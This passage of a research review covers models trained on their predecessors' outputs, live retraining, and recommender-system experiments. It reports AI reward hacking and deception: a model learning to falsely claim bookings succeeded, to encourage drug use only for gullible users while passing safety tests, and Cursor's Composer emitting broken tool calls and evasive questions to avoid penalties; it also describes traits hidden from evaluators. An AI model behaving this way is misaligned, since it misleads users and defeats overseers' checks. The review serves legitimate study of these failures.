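In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait grows when each model trains on its predecessor's outputs. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. They gave models one of seven traits by training the original model on a few examples of it. The traits included sycophancy, misanthropy, a tendency to give harmful advice, superstitious optimism about luck, and a mystical style that they called "bliss".

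In the simplest version, each new model started from the original weights and was trained to imitate the previous model's outputs, with no selection. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly the trait appeared in each model's answers to 12 questions, on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait.

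Traits mostly persisted or faded. They grew stronger in only 12 of the 270 runs that trained on free-form documents. Training on chat replies gave similar results, though small changes to the setup could reverse the outcome. Belief in luck grew when the researchers started with 24 examples and generated 30 or 40 new ones per cycle, but it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle when they started with 26.

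Roe and colleagues reran several of the amplified chat cases ten times with different random seeds. Belief in luck did not grow again in any of the ten reruns, while sycophancy grew again in five. When they also retrained the first model, no rerun reproduced the growth. In some of the document cases, the growth was more robust to changes in the training settings. Growth usually damaged the text, and one model from the belief-in-luck runs ended up answering almost entirely in emojis.

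These results are less reassuring about harmful traits that a predecessor already has. Bliss stayed at about the same level with 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, and with enough data it lasted at least 20 cycles. Commercial developers use far more data than that, so a successor trained to imitate its predecessor's replies may well keep its harmful traits.

In each cycle, Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the newest model's replies more likely and the original model's replies less likely. When each cycle started from the previous model's weights, traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The replies still scored fairly well for coherence, although sentences became much shorter. When every cycle restarted from the original weights, the growth mostly vanished. The one exception combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate,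 and there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. Plain imitation did not reproduce the effect, even when the weights were carried forward.

These results are compatible with the gains in planning because selecting outputs has a different effect from copying them. If 20% of a model's replies are sycophantic, about 20% of an unselected sample will be too, and a model that copies the sample well will have the same rate. Selection changes the rate in the same direction every time. VAL always favored working plans, and the preference training always favored the newer model, which had more of the trait, over the original. A model that continues from its predecessor's weights starts from the level already reached, while a restarted model must relearn the whole trait from a limited set of comparisons.

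Restarting from old weights is therefore only a partial defense. In their main text, Corrêa and colleagues describe training each generation from the one before, but in their appendix they explain that every generation started from the original Qwen model. Performance still improved, because training on the selected attempts passed the progress on. If users select for sycophancy as consistently as VAL selected for correct plans, restarting may not prevent sycophancy from growing.

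Copying without selection can also change a model's abilities or biases. In the control experiment, training without selection improved planning somewhat, probably because the model became better at following the format. Roe and colleagues cite work by Wang and others in which a political bias grew as GPT-2, an older model, trained repeatedly on its own political articles. Roe and colleagues tested only two model families, Qwen3 and Llama 3, and their preference training involved no people and assumed that users always prefer the newer model.

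### Repeated training from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a language model to score highly on a reward model of people's preferences. The language model often learns to write replies that score well but that people wouldn't like, which is called overoptimization. Developers can respond by collecting new comparisons of the latest language model's replies, retraining the reward model and repeating the process.

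In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model. A much larger reward model replaced the human raters, so the researchers could measure exactly how far the trained reward models' scores differed from the ratings they were supposed to predict.

In the first round, the raters' average score fell below zero as the language model moved far from its starting point. In later rounds the reward models became more accurate and this collapse disappeared, as long as the language model restarted from its original weights. Gains slowed after about three rounds, and slight overoptimization remained after four. Fresh comparisons helped because they covered the replies the latest model was producing, much as in the coverage improvement theorem of Kim and colleagues.

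Reward models also did better when trained on the comparisons from every round than when trained on only the newest ones or on a fixed-size sample. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well than training on all the comparisons, though the gap was smaller with larger reward models.

Restarting the language model from its original weights was again the most robust choice. Models that continued from the previous round's weights did not recover once they had learned to exploit a faulty reward model. Their average score from the raters stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the later reward models were better. Models that started each round from weights between the old and new ones improved steadily but still scored below the restarted models. However, restarting discards useful training along with the errors.

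The simulated raters were right by definition, and their preferences never changed, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when real raters reward flattery.

### Simulated users who reward manipulation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied unreliable raters some months before OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, over several rounds of conversations with simulated users. After each round, they updated the model on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then collected new conversations from the updated version.

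The model learned harmful behavior within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, users gave the model poor ratings for admitting it, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted approval for taking drugs or stealing. Larger models of another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful.

A model can learn harmful behavior even if only a few users reward it. In one version of the experiment, 98% of the therapy users gave low ratings to harmful encouragement and 2% gave high ratings. The background information implied that this 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize them and to encourage harm only in their conversations, because this earned the highest ratings overall. If a test scores each conversation as safe or unsafe, this behavior lowers the average over all users by at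 most two percentage points. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They mixed in standard safety training data. Even when this made up three quarters of the training data, the therapy model remained about as harmful, but it scored better on the public tests.
- They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead began to talk users out of making them, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

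The equivalence proof may explain why filtering had this effect. With a filter, a conversation receives the hidden reward if the user approves of it and the filter accepts it. Training then favors any harmful behavior that pleases users and that the filter misses.

The researchers simulated users with language models that they deliberately set to reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four scenarios, in which users enjoy the results of taking bad advice, was unrealistic. The experiments show what a model can learn from such users, but they don't measure how many real users behave this way.

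### Traits hidden in neutral data

A developer who removes every harmful conversation from a log may still pass on some of the predecessor's traits. Cloud and others reported in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in several forms in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything except numbers and separators. Then they trained a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. In many cases the student began to name the teacher's animal as its favorite.

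The instruction to love an animal slightly changes which digits the teacher chooses. Schrodi and others found that the effect depends on a small number of positions where teachers with different traits would choose different digits. When they left these positions out of training, the effect mostly disappeared.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank et al., 2026) explains how digits can transmit a liking for owls. Telling the teacher model to like owls has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector, or list of numbers, to its internal activations. This vector affects both what the model says about owls and which digits it chooses. A student model that learns to reproduce the digits acquires a similar vector, and with it the liking for owls. The trait usually fails to pass between unrelated models because the same vector would have different effects in a different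 model, but this doesn't protect a successor that shares its predecessor's base model.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Transmission was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained all the original weights instead. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

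How often the student showed its teacher's preference also depended on the system prompt. In one case, a student was trained on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that said the student was ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned a wolf in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 8.9% for the model before this training. The rate fell to 13% with no system prompt and to under 1% with a prompt that said the model was Qwen.

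Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to transmit traits, but the instability also makes a hidden trait harder to find. A developer who tested this student without a standing instruction would see little sign of its obsession with wolves, but the obsession would reappear whenever a customer used the right instruction. LoRA's role in commercial models is also uncertain. Cloud and others found strong and consistent effects in models they trained through OpenAI's paid service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

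Later experiments have used data more like a chat log. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits could pass between models through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. This happened even when the paraphrases contradicted the trait, and keyword analysis found no trace of it in them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and others in which traits passed between different base models when the prompts covered many subjects. The filtered text in that work, however, still contained some associations with the trait, which a developer might detect.

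Developers may do better to examine the successor than to search the log. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the weights that LoRA added, without using the training data. It isn't clear whether the variety of subjects, users and standing instructions in real logs strengthens or weakens the transmission of traits.

### Model collapse

Repeated copying can also remove rare knowledge. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes "model collapse", in which models trained on their predecessors' text first lose the rare parts of the original data, then converge on a narrow range of outputs that may bear little resemblance to that data.

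The main cause is chance. Suppose one reply in 10,000 warns of a rare drug interaction, and a log contains 10,000 replies. The probability that none of them includes the warning is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

A successor that copied this log perfectly would never give the warning, so no later log would contain it either. Training errors and limits on what a network can represent add to this loss of information.

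Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model, and passages from Wikipedia. Each model wrote continuations of the passages, and the next model trained on those continuations. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails. The models became clearly worse at predicting real text when the researchers kept none of the original data, but only slightly worse when each generation also trained on a random 10% of it. The experiment may overstate how quickly chatbots would collapse, because the researchers generated text by searching for the most probable continuations, which removes variety before the next model trains.

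In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that developers usually add new data to old data instead of replacing it. They trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each generation write a new collection of the same size. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories when each collection replaced the last, but stayed as good or improved slightly when the collections accumulated alongside the originals. Training on a larger amount of purely synthetic data slowed the decline but did not stop it.

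For simple linear models, Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that accumulating data keeps the error within a fixed limit. Generation i adds an error proportional to 1/i², because its output is a shrinking part of a growing dataset. After 100 generations, the total is at most about 1.6 times the first generation's error. If each dataset replaces the last, the total is 100 times the first generation's error. If the datasets grow but contain only synthetic data, it is about five times that error and keeps rising slowly.

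Accumulation doesn't solve every form of the problem. In the image experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, errors still grew slowly and the pictures lost details such as glasses. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and that biased selection can speed it up. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof by Dohmatob and others that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

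That proof and the results on accumulation can both hold because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors grow without limit over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data continues to reduce them. A model could stop improving without ever getting worse. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data and emphasizes adding enough fresh real data in every cycle.

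Some developers may be able to replace part of that real data with reliable checking. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method in which a strong labeler supplies verified answers to new synthetic questions that target the current model's weaknesses. Each generation starts from the same base model and trains on all the verified data so far. Corrêa and colleagues used a similar combination of checking data, accumulating it and restarting, and saw no sign of collapse in ten generations of planners. They don't know whether selecting data this way prevents collapse or only delays it.

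Chat logs have an advantage over the purely synthetic text in many of these experiments, because people write the questions and reactions. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human interactions to become more valuable as model-written text spreads. But new questions don't restore an answer that the model no longer gives. A developer can watch for such losses by testing every generation on rare but important cases, such as the drug interaction, because losing one would hardly change an average score.

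## Live experiments in recommender systems

Most experiments on successive generations of language models use simulated users or automatic checkers. Companies routinely test changes to recommender systems on real users, however, usually with an A/B test. The company randomly assigns some users to the new version and the rest to the old one, then compares how the two groups behave.

An ordinary A/B test can't show how a log affects the models that later train on it. Suppose a video service gives 2% of its users a recommender that sometimes tries unfamiliar videos. Their reactions go into the same log as everyone else's, and both versions of the recommender retrain on that log every day. If the trials reveal that many people like a new cooking channel, both versions learn to recommend it, so the test shows no difference. But only the 2% were shown the videos that nobody liked, so the exploring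 version may look worse. The total benefit will also be small, because 2% of users produce too little data to change the log much. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the shared log and the small amount of data as reasons why such tests often produce neutral or negative results.

### Training successors on separate logs

Su and colleagues solved this with a data-diverted experiment, in which each model trains only on the log from its own group of users. They ran it on 5% of the traffic of a short-video service with billions of users. One group got the normal recommender, which shows the videos with the highest predicted relevance. The other got a version that explores using Thompson sampling. This method draws a random score for each video from the model's range of plausible scores, then ranks the videos by those draws.

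Suppose a familiar video has a predicted relevance of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a new one has 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The normal recommender always ranks the familiar video higher, but the exploring one puts the new video first about 31% of the time. If more data confirms the estimate of 0.55 and reduces its standard deviation to 0.02, that share falls to about 4%, so exploration fades as the model learns. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers trained five copies of the model's final layers from different random starting points and measured how much their predictions varied.

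A parallel experiment compared the models trained on the two logs. The same system served both models to users, without deliberate exploration. The model trained on the exploring system's log made less uncertain predictions and satisfied users more, and its advantage kept growing over three months.

The two models differed only in the log they learned from, so this is a direct live test of how a predecessor's choices affect its successor. A test of a week or two would have missed much of the benefit. The comparison doesn't include the downside for the people who received the exploratory recommendations, so it shows that the exploratory log was more valuable but not that collecting it was worthwhile overall. Both models also trained on a small part of the service's data, and exploration might help less with the full log, which contains more accidental variety.

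### Exploration and the supply of videos

Exploration can also change which videos succeed. An ordinary A/B test misses this effect too, because both groups of users choose from the same videos, and a video that becomes popular in one group can spread to the other. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users. Each group could see only its own videos, and all of a creator's videos went to the same group. Each group's share of the videos also had to match its share of the users. If 5% of users explored the whole catalog instead of 5% of it, each video would get only a twentieth as many trials.

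The exploring system reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it no longer qualified for these places, and the researchers counted only the reactions that came afterwards. More than twice as many videos then received over 100 positive reactions within a week. Over three months, the number with more than 10,000 rose by 48%, and the number with more than 10 million by 54%. So the exploring system found future hits as well as videos with a small audience. Its lead widened over time because creators in its group made more videos that attracted an audience.

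Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger supply of videos by hiding a random share of them from each user for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell. The drop was larger when they hid more videos, and it grew over time. They infer that adding successful videos would raise satisfaction. This inference is plausible but indirect, because hiding videos at random also removes established favorites. The researchers acknowledge that the benefit may level off in a large catalog. They used a model that predicts survey answers to measure satisfaction, so the result depends on the model's accuracy.

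A gentler form of exploration did well even in an ordinary test. The researchers added Thompson sampling to the ranking model for 0.3% of traffic over six weeks. Positive reactions to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. Exploration can therefore immediately benefit users who like new material.

### Symbiosis bias

When two algorithms train on a shared log, each one's performance depends partly on data the other produced. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. An A/B test is supposed to predict how outcomes would differ if everybody used the new algorithm instead of the old one. In either case, the algorithm would learn only from the consequences of its own recommendations. A good test should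 therefore preserve the feedback loop within each algorithm and remove the one between them.

Brennan and colleagues looked for this bias in an experiment on a recommender with millions of users. The company randomly assigned whole countries to either the existing algorithm or one that boosted recently published content. Users in the countries with the existing algorithm also began to consume newer content. Among these countries, engagement with the boosted content was higher where users' past viewing overlapped more with that of users in the boosted countries. This pattern would be expected if the shared model had learned which new items people liked from reactions in the boosted countries.

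Assigning whole countries makes it less likely that users heard about the new content from friends in the other group, but doesn't rule it out, because countries that watch the same things often share a language, and their people may follow the same creators elsewhere. The degree of overlap also wasn't random. Still, the pattern fits the shared-log explanation well, and the bias would make the boost look weaker than it was.

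Brennan and colleagues found in simulations and in theory that the bias is often lopsided, with one algorithm gaining more from its competitor's data than the competitor gains in return. A company that measures a small improvement will care if the bias leads it to choose the worse algorithm, though it may not care whether the true figure is 20% or 25%.

### When the worse algorithm wins

Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that this can happen. They study bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. A greedy algorithm always chooses the option with the highest average reward so far, so it never explores.

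Suppose users enjoy 60% of cooking videos and 70% of gardening videos, but the first few gardening videos happen to do badly. On its own, the greedy algorithm keeps recommending cooking and satisfies 60% of users. An exploring algorithm recommends at random 10% of the time and otherwise chooses the option with the better record. Once it has learned that gardening is better, it satisfies 69.5%. If the two share a log, the exploring algorithm's trials correct the greedy algorithm's mistake. The greedy algorithm then recommends only gardening and satisfies 70%, so it wins the test by half a percentage point. If a company then released the greedy algorithm to everyone, it would lose the trials that produced this result, and nothing would correct the next mistake of this kind.

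Li and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. When the greedy algorithm runs alone, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users. When it shares a log with an algorithm that explores sensibly, its regret stays below a fixed limit, however many users there are. The exploring algorithm still loses reward on its trials, so the greedy one looks better in the test, even though it performs worse when each runs alone. The test also understates the size of the difference, because the measured gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, while the true gap grows in proportion to that number.

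A shared-log test still identifies the better algorithm when the worse one explores too much, because sharing the log doesn't prevent the losses from its unnecessary trials. A company can therefore trust the test more when the apparent loser explores less than the winner. If the winner explores less, it may have won only because the log was shared.

Companies already release new features to a gradually increasing share of users, and Li and colleagues suggest using these rollouts to check for such a reversal. For example, the greedy version might beat the exploring one by half a point at every stage, while satisfaction across both groups falls from 69% to 66% as the greedy version's share of users rises from 10% to 90%. If the greedy version were better, moving users to it should have raised average satisfaction. The fall suggests that both versions are getting worse because fewer people are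 exploring.

The test takes few resources, but it compares different periods, so a holiday or a change in the catalog could cause a similar fall. Each stage must also last long enough for the models to retrain. If later stages inherit the log from earlier ones, the greedy version may still benefit from old exploration, which would hide the problem. The proofs cover a fixed set of options with constant average rewards, which is much simpler than a catalog that gains new videos every minute.

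### The cost of keeping logs apart

Separate logs remove the bias but leave each model with less data. Brennan and colleagues warn that this can create a new bias, because having less data may reduce one algorithm's performance more than the other's, especially if its group is smaller. A company can reduce the problem by comparing two groups of equal size and keeping everyone else on the old system, outside the comparison. Separate logs also require the company to train and store two sets of models for each test, which becomes expensive when it runs many tests at once.

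Other ways of dividing the traffic also have drawbacks. A company can group users with similar tastes and assign each group to one algorithm, which keeps most of the relevant data together, but tastes overlap between groups. It can also switch all users back and forth between the algorithms, but then each algorithm benefits from what happened during the other's turn.

Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, proposes training both models on the shared log, with a separate weight for each record in each model. A classifier estimates the chance that a record came from the new algorithm's group. The record's weight for training the new model is this chance divided by the share of users in that group. Suppose half the users are in each group, and three quarters of the records of long videos come from the new algorithm. Each of these records then counts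 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times for the new model and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times for the old one. A record equally likely to come from either group counts in full for both models. Si proves that, with accurate probabilities, these weights restore each algorithm's own data distribution with the least possible variance.

Si tested this on 1.28 million simulated users. Two recommenders differed only in how much weight they gave to the chance that a user would finish a video, and the test measured the effect on the share of short videos shown. The table gives the average error in that effect, how much the result varied across 100 repetitions, and how often the method found a significant difference between two identical recommenders, which should be 5% of the time at the usual threshold.

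| Training during the test | Average error (percentage points) | Standard deviation (percentage points) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared log | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| No retraining | 1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate logs | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weighted shared log | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Separate logs were nearly unbiased but almost always gave a false alarm. Two identical algorithms that train on different users come to behave differently by chance, and the standard formula for statistical error doesn't account for this. With only 20% of users in the new group, separate logs were about as biased as the shared log. Weighting had a much smaller error in both cases, but it also gave far too many false alarms for this measure. For viewing time, the false alarm rate was 9% with weighting and 65% with separate logs. Si concludes that both methods need new ways to calculate uncertainty.

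A company can also drop the records that would mislead a model most. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) does this for online advertising, where a model picks an ad for each page view and bids for the space. The old model's log contains only the auctions it won, so a new model trained on that log learns from ads it wouldn't have picked, in auctions it might have lost. The researchers run the new model on each of the old model's records and drop those where the new model ranks the ad too low or would have bid much less.

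In the simulation, the two models picked different ads in 80% of the old model's records. Keeping only the records where they agreed left 22%. In all ten repetitions, a model trained on these records and its own log behaved more like one trained without interference than a model trained only on its own log did. Sharing all the records led to a deviation about 13 times as large.

Oh and colleagues found weaker evidence in a small live test, which ran five models for three days for one advertiser. Cost per click was 19.58 units of local currency for the reference model, which had trained only on its own log while serving all the traffic. It was 20.02 for a model that dropped records where it would have bid less, 10.74 for separate logs, and 9.73 for full sharing. The 95% intervals are so wide (13.33 to 32.16 for the reference model and 5.95 to 20.08 for full sharing) that the order could be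 due to chance.

Filtering and weighting make a comparison fairer, but they don't necessarily produce the best successor. Both reduce the influence of records of actions that the new model seldom takes, and those records may show that one of these actions is better. A company could train on restricted data while it decides which algorithm to use, then train the chosen algorithm on all the data, correcting for how the data were generated.

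### Correcting for the old recommender's choices

In 2019, Minmin Chen, Alex Beutel and others at Google described training a YouTube recommender with REINFORCE on a log from other policies. Videos that the old recommenders had shown often would have got more updates simply because they appeared more often in the log. The researchers used importance weights to correct for this.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two simulations from their study. In one, ten items have rewards from 1 to 10. The old policy shows the item with reward i with probability (11 − i)/55, so it shows the worst item most often and earns 4 on average. Without the correction, the new policy ends up choosing each item in proportion to its reward times its old probability, as in the curation of ibuprofen answers. It chooses the best item only 4.5% of the time and earns 5.5 on average. With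 the correction, it finds the best item and earns 10.

YouTube shows several videos at once, so a policy that puts all its probability on one video is not ideal. In one simulation, one item has a reward of 10, another has 9 and the rest have 1. The standard correction chooses the best item almost every time. A version designed for lists of two weakens the training updates that favor an item already likely to be on the list, and it gives the best item a probability of about 0.6 and the next about 0.4.

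Live A/B tests at YouTube supported the method. In one test, the standard correction changed a measure of what the system recommended by a factor of three. The developers added the improvements in stages, using each stage as the control for the next, so the separate gains can't be added together.

The correction requires the old policy's probabilities, which a large service may not have stored. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on the YouTube work. It estimates the probabilities with a separate model and multiplies the weights over several steps of a user's session, so errors in the estimates can compound, as they do over the tokens of a long reply.

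Pinterest, where users save and share images, avoids estimating probabilities by randomizing a small share of its traffic. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest*, wanted to learn when the service should look for products to recommend. For the randomized requests, the equivalent of a coin flip decides whether to look. To estimate how well a new policy would do, the researchers keep only the records where the policy's decision matches the coin flip, and average the outcomes.

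These estimates agreed closely with live tests on outcomes that the decision directly controls. For one policy, the estimates from the log were 78.5% fewer product searches and 18.1% fewer impressions, and the live reductions were 77.4% and 19.3%. Estimates for clicks were less exact, and those for whole sessions were reliable only as trends. The effects of policies based on the estimated difference between searching and not searching were also harder to predict, because errors in both estimates add up. In the best live version, Pinterest made about 40% fewer product searches, and users saved 1.1% more images on the page under test, with no significant change in the main measure of shopping.

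### When exploration fails

*From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging test on the video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping service. The researchers wanted to show users more categories they had not seen in the past 15 days. When they added random videos from such categories to the candidates for each user's feed, the number of new categories users encountered rose by only 0.12% and video views fell by 0.17%. Neither change was statistically significant.

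The paper traces the failure to the ranking model's predictions for unfamiliar material. The model predicted 4% more clicks than users made on ordinary videos, 15% more on videos from unfamiliar categories, and 24% more when the system boosted those unfamiliar videos. When the model has little data about how a user responds to a category, it falls back on the average for people who already watch it. That average is too high for someone who has never chosen to watch the category, so the model errs in the opposite direction from pessimistic scoring.

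Fan and colleagues then spent 30 days collecting videos that the model had scored highly for a user but that had not fitted into the feed, and gave the ones from unfamiliar categories another chance to be shown. Users encountered 3.5% more new categories and watched 2.6% more videos to the end. When videos were collected for only one day, the gain in new categories was 0.55% and not significant. The method has served tens of millions of daily users for over six months.

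This is good evidence that a service should choose unfamiliar videos carefully, but the random version may have had benefits that the test couldn't detect. Reactions to random videos are well suited to correcting a model's inflated predictions. Fan and colleagues report that each test ran for more than a week, but they didn't compare successors trained on different logs. Su and colleagues made that kind of comparison in their data-diverted experiment and found a benefit that grew for months.

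The successful method also explores much less than its results suggest. It shows people categories that are new to them but that the model is already confident about, so the log gains little information about videos that the model wrongly scores low. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherits the model's blind spots. The method barely helped people who seldom use the service, for whom the model had few stored predictions. Su and colleagues' Thompson sampling lies between the two approaches. It favors videos that might be good and gives uncertain ones a better chance of being shown, without choosing at random.

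### A reminder to sleep

Even a small change can affect later recommendations if users' reactions to it enter the log. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video services in the spring of 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the service raised the clips' scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. About 18% of the chosen users received a clip, compared with 2% of the others.

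The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During the campaign week, the chosen users spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. The weekly effect on night use fell from 13.8% to 3.6% by the eighth week after the campaign but remained statistically significant throughout. Total use stayed nearly 1% higher for six weeks. At most one of the roughly 400 videos in a user's daily feed had been boosted.

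Luo and colleagues argue that the clips acted as forced exploration. The recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity entertainment, so it had little data showing that they liked it. Their reactions to the clips supplied that data, and the recommender changed what it showed them. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games in the chosen users' recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the control group's, the share of anime was 2.5% higher, and the share of books was 2.4% lower. Categories previously correlated with celebrity videos generally gained the most. Use of live streams, which a different system recommends, didn't change.

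Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the extra use, but why it did so is less certain. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so people who watch more at night may get more games and anime for that reason alone. A lasting habit of watching late could explain both the extra use and part of the change in the feed. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in the later weeks, much less than games, which is surprising if the clips had revealed an unmet demand for celebrities. Luo and colleagues also point to a larger rise in celebrity recommendations among users who had previously received a moderate amount of them, but the differences between user groups are not statistically significant.

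The control group may have been affected too, since the recommender trains on everyone's reactions. Luo and colleagues expect that this made the measured effect too small, though probably not by much with only a tenth of users in the campaign. A data-diverted version of the experiment could directly test their explanation that the recommender's learning caused the lasting increase. The service would show the clips to all the chosen users but exclude a random half's reactions from training. If the explanation is right, that half should return to its old habits sooner.

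## Reports from language model products that learn from use

Companies that retrain language models on live use have mostly published accounts of their own products, with fewer controls than the recommender experiments. These accounts are good evidence that a failure can happen, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing one. They are weak evidence of how often failures happen, because companies describe only the failures they found and chose to disclose. An A/B test between an old model and its update shows whether the update helped, but the update may include several changes, and the test doesn't show which of them helped. To measure how much training on the logs helped, the company would need a third group of users, whose model had received the same amount of training on other data.

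### Retraining a coding model every few hours

The code editor Cursor has its own model, Composer, which reads files, runs commands and edits the user's program. Cursor first trains it by reinforcement learning in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described a further stage that trains Composer on real sessions, because users are much harder to simulate than computers.

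In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version of its model, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if they show no significant decline. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

The short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy and the importance weights close to 1. Jackson and colleagues explain that the rewards are noisy, so even on-policy training needs large batches to make progress. Older data would make progress harder and make training more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

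Live training has drawbacks that simulation doesn't. In the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, says that processors sit idle for long periods during on-policy training. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies infrastructure for the training, adds that in simulation a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and comparing the attempts shows which ones went better than usual. A real request gets one attempt, so a success may mean the edit was good or only that the task was easy. The model must also be good before live training begins, because people won't use a bad one and so won't give it feedback.

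The speed of the cycle limits which outcomes can count toward the reward. Users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit. A bug that appears three weeks later comes too late to change the reward for the edit that caused it. Cassano expects to lengthen the cycle as agents take on longer tasks.

In Cursor's A/B tests of the improved Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The faster responses could explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

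The measure of retained edits is also ambiguous, because it can rise when a model attempts fewer edits. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 80 need easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 need risky edits, of which they keep half. Users then keep 82 of the 100 edits. If the model stopped attempting the risky ones, users would keep 90% of its edits but only 72 in total. The published results don't include how often each version made an edit, and at one point Composer began to avoid risky edits.

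### Two gaps in Cursor's training data

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which must follow a fixed format. Cursor originally left examples with invalid tool calls out of the training data. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and Composer succeeds at some kind of task 20% of the time. An attempt then scores −0.6 on average, so training makes attempts less likely. Broken calls become more likely as a result, because their records never reach training and they receive no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and scoring them as failures, so a broken call now scores −1, which is worse than the average attempt.

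This gap arose because Cursor removed broken calls it had recorded, not because of how the predecessor behaved. Cursor may have removed them because malformed records look like useless data. The remaining data made a bad action look harmless, as with the filter that deletes reports of overdoses.

The other failure came from the reward, part of which depended on the edits Composer made. Composer could not lose reward for an edit it did not make, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave it no reason to limit its questions to those requests. Composer would have edited far less often if they had not noticed and adjusted the reward.

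The reward did not distinguish useful questions, which lead to better edits, from evasive ones, which only delay the work. The log probably contained enough information to tell them apart, since it would show how the user answered and what the model did next. A score that also reflected whether the user's task eventually got done would distinguish them, although long tasks make it harder to tell which step deserves the credit.

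Cursor could release more than 1,700 versions a year at a rate of one every five hours, so we can learn little about how often retraining goes wrong from the two failures it describes. Both failures would show up in simple counts of broken calls and edits, but others may not.

### Whether real users expose cheating

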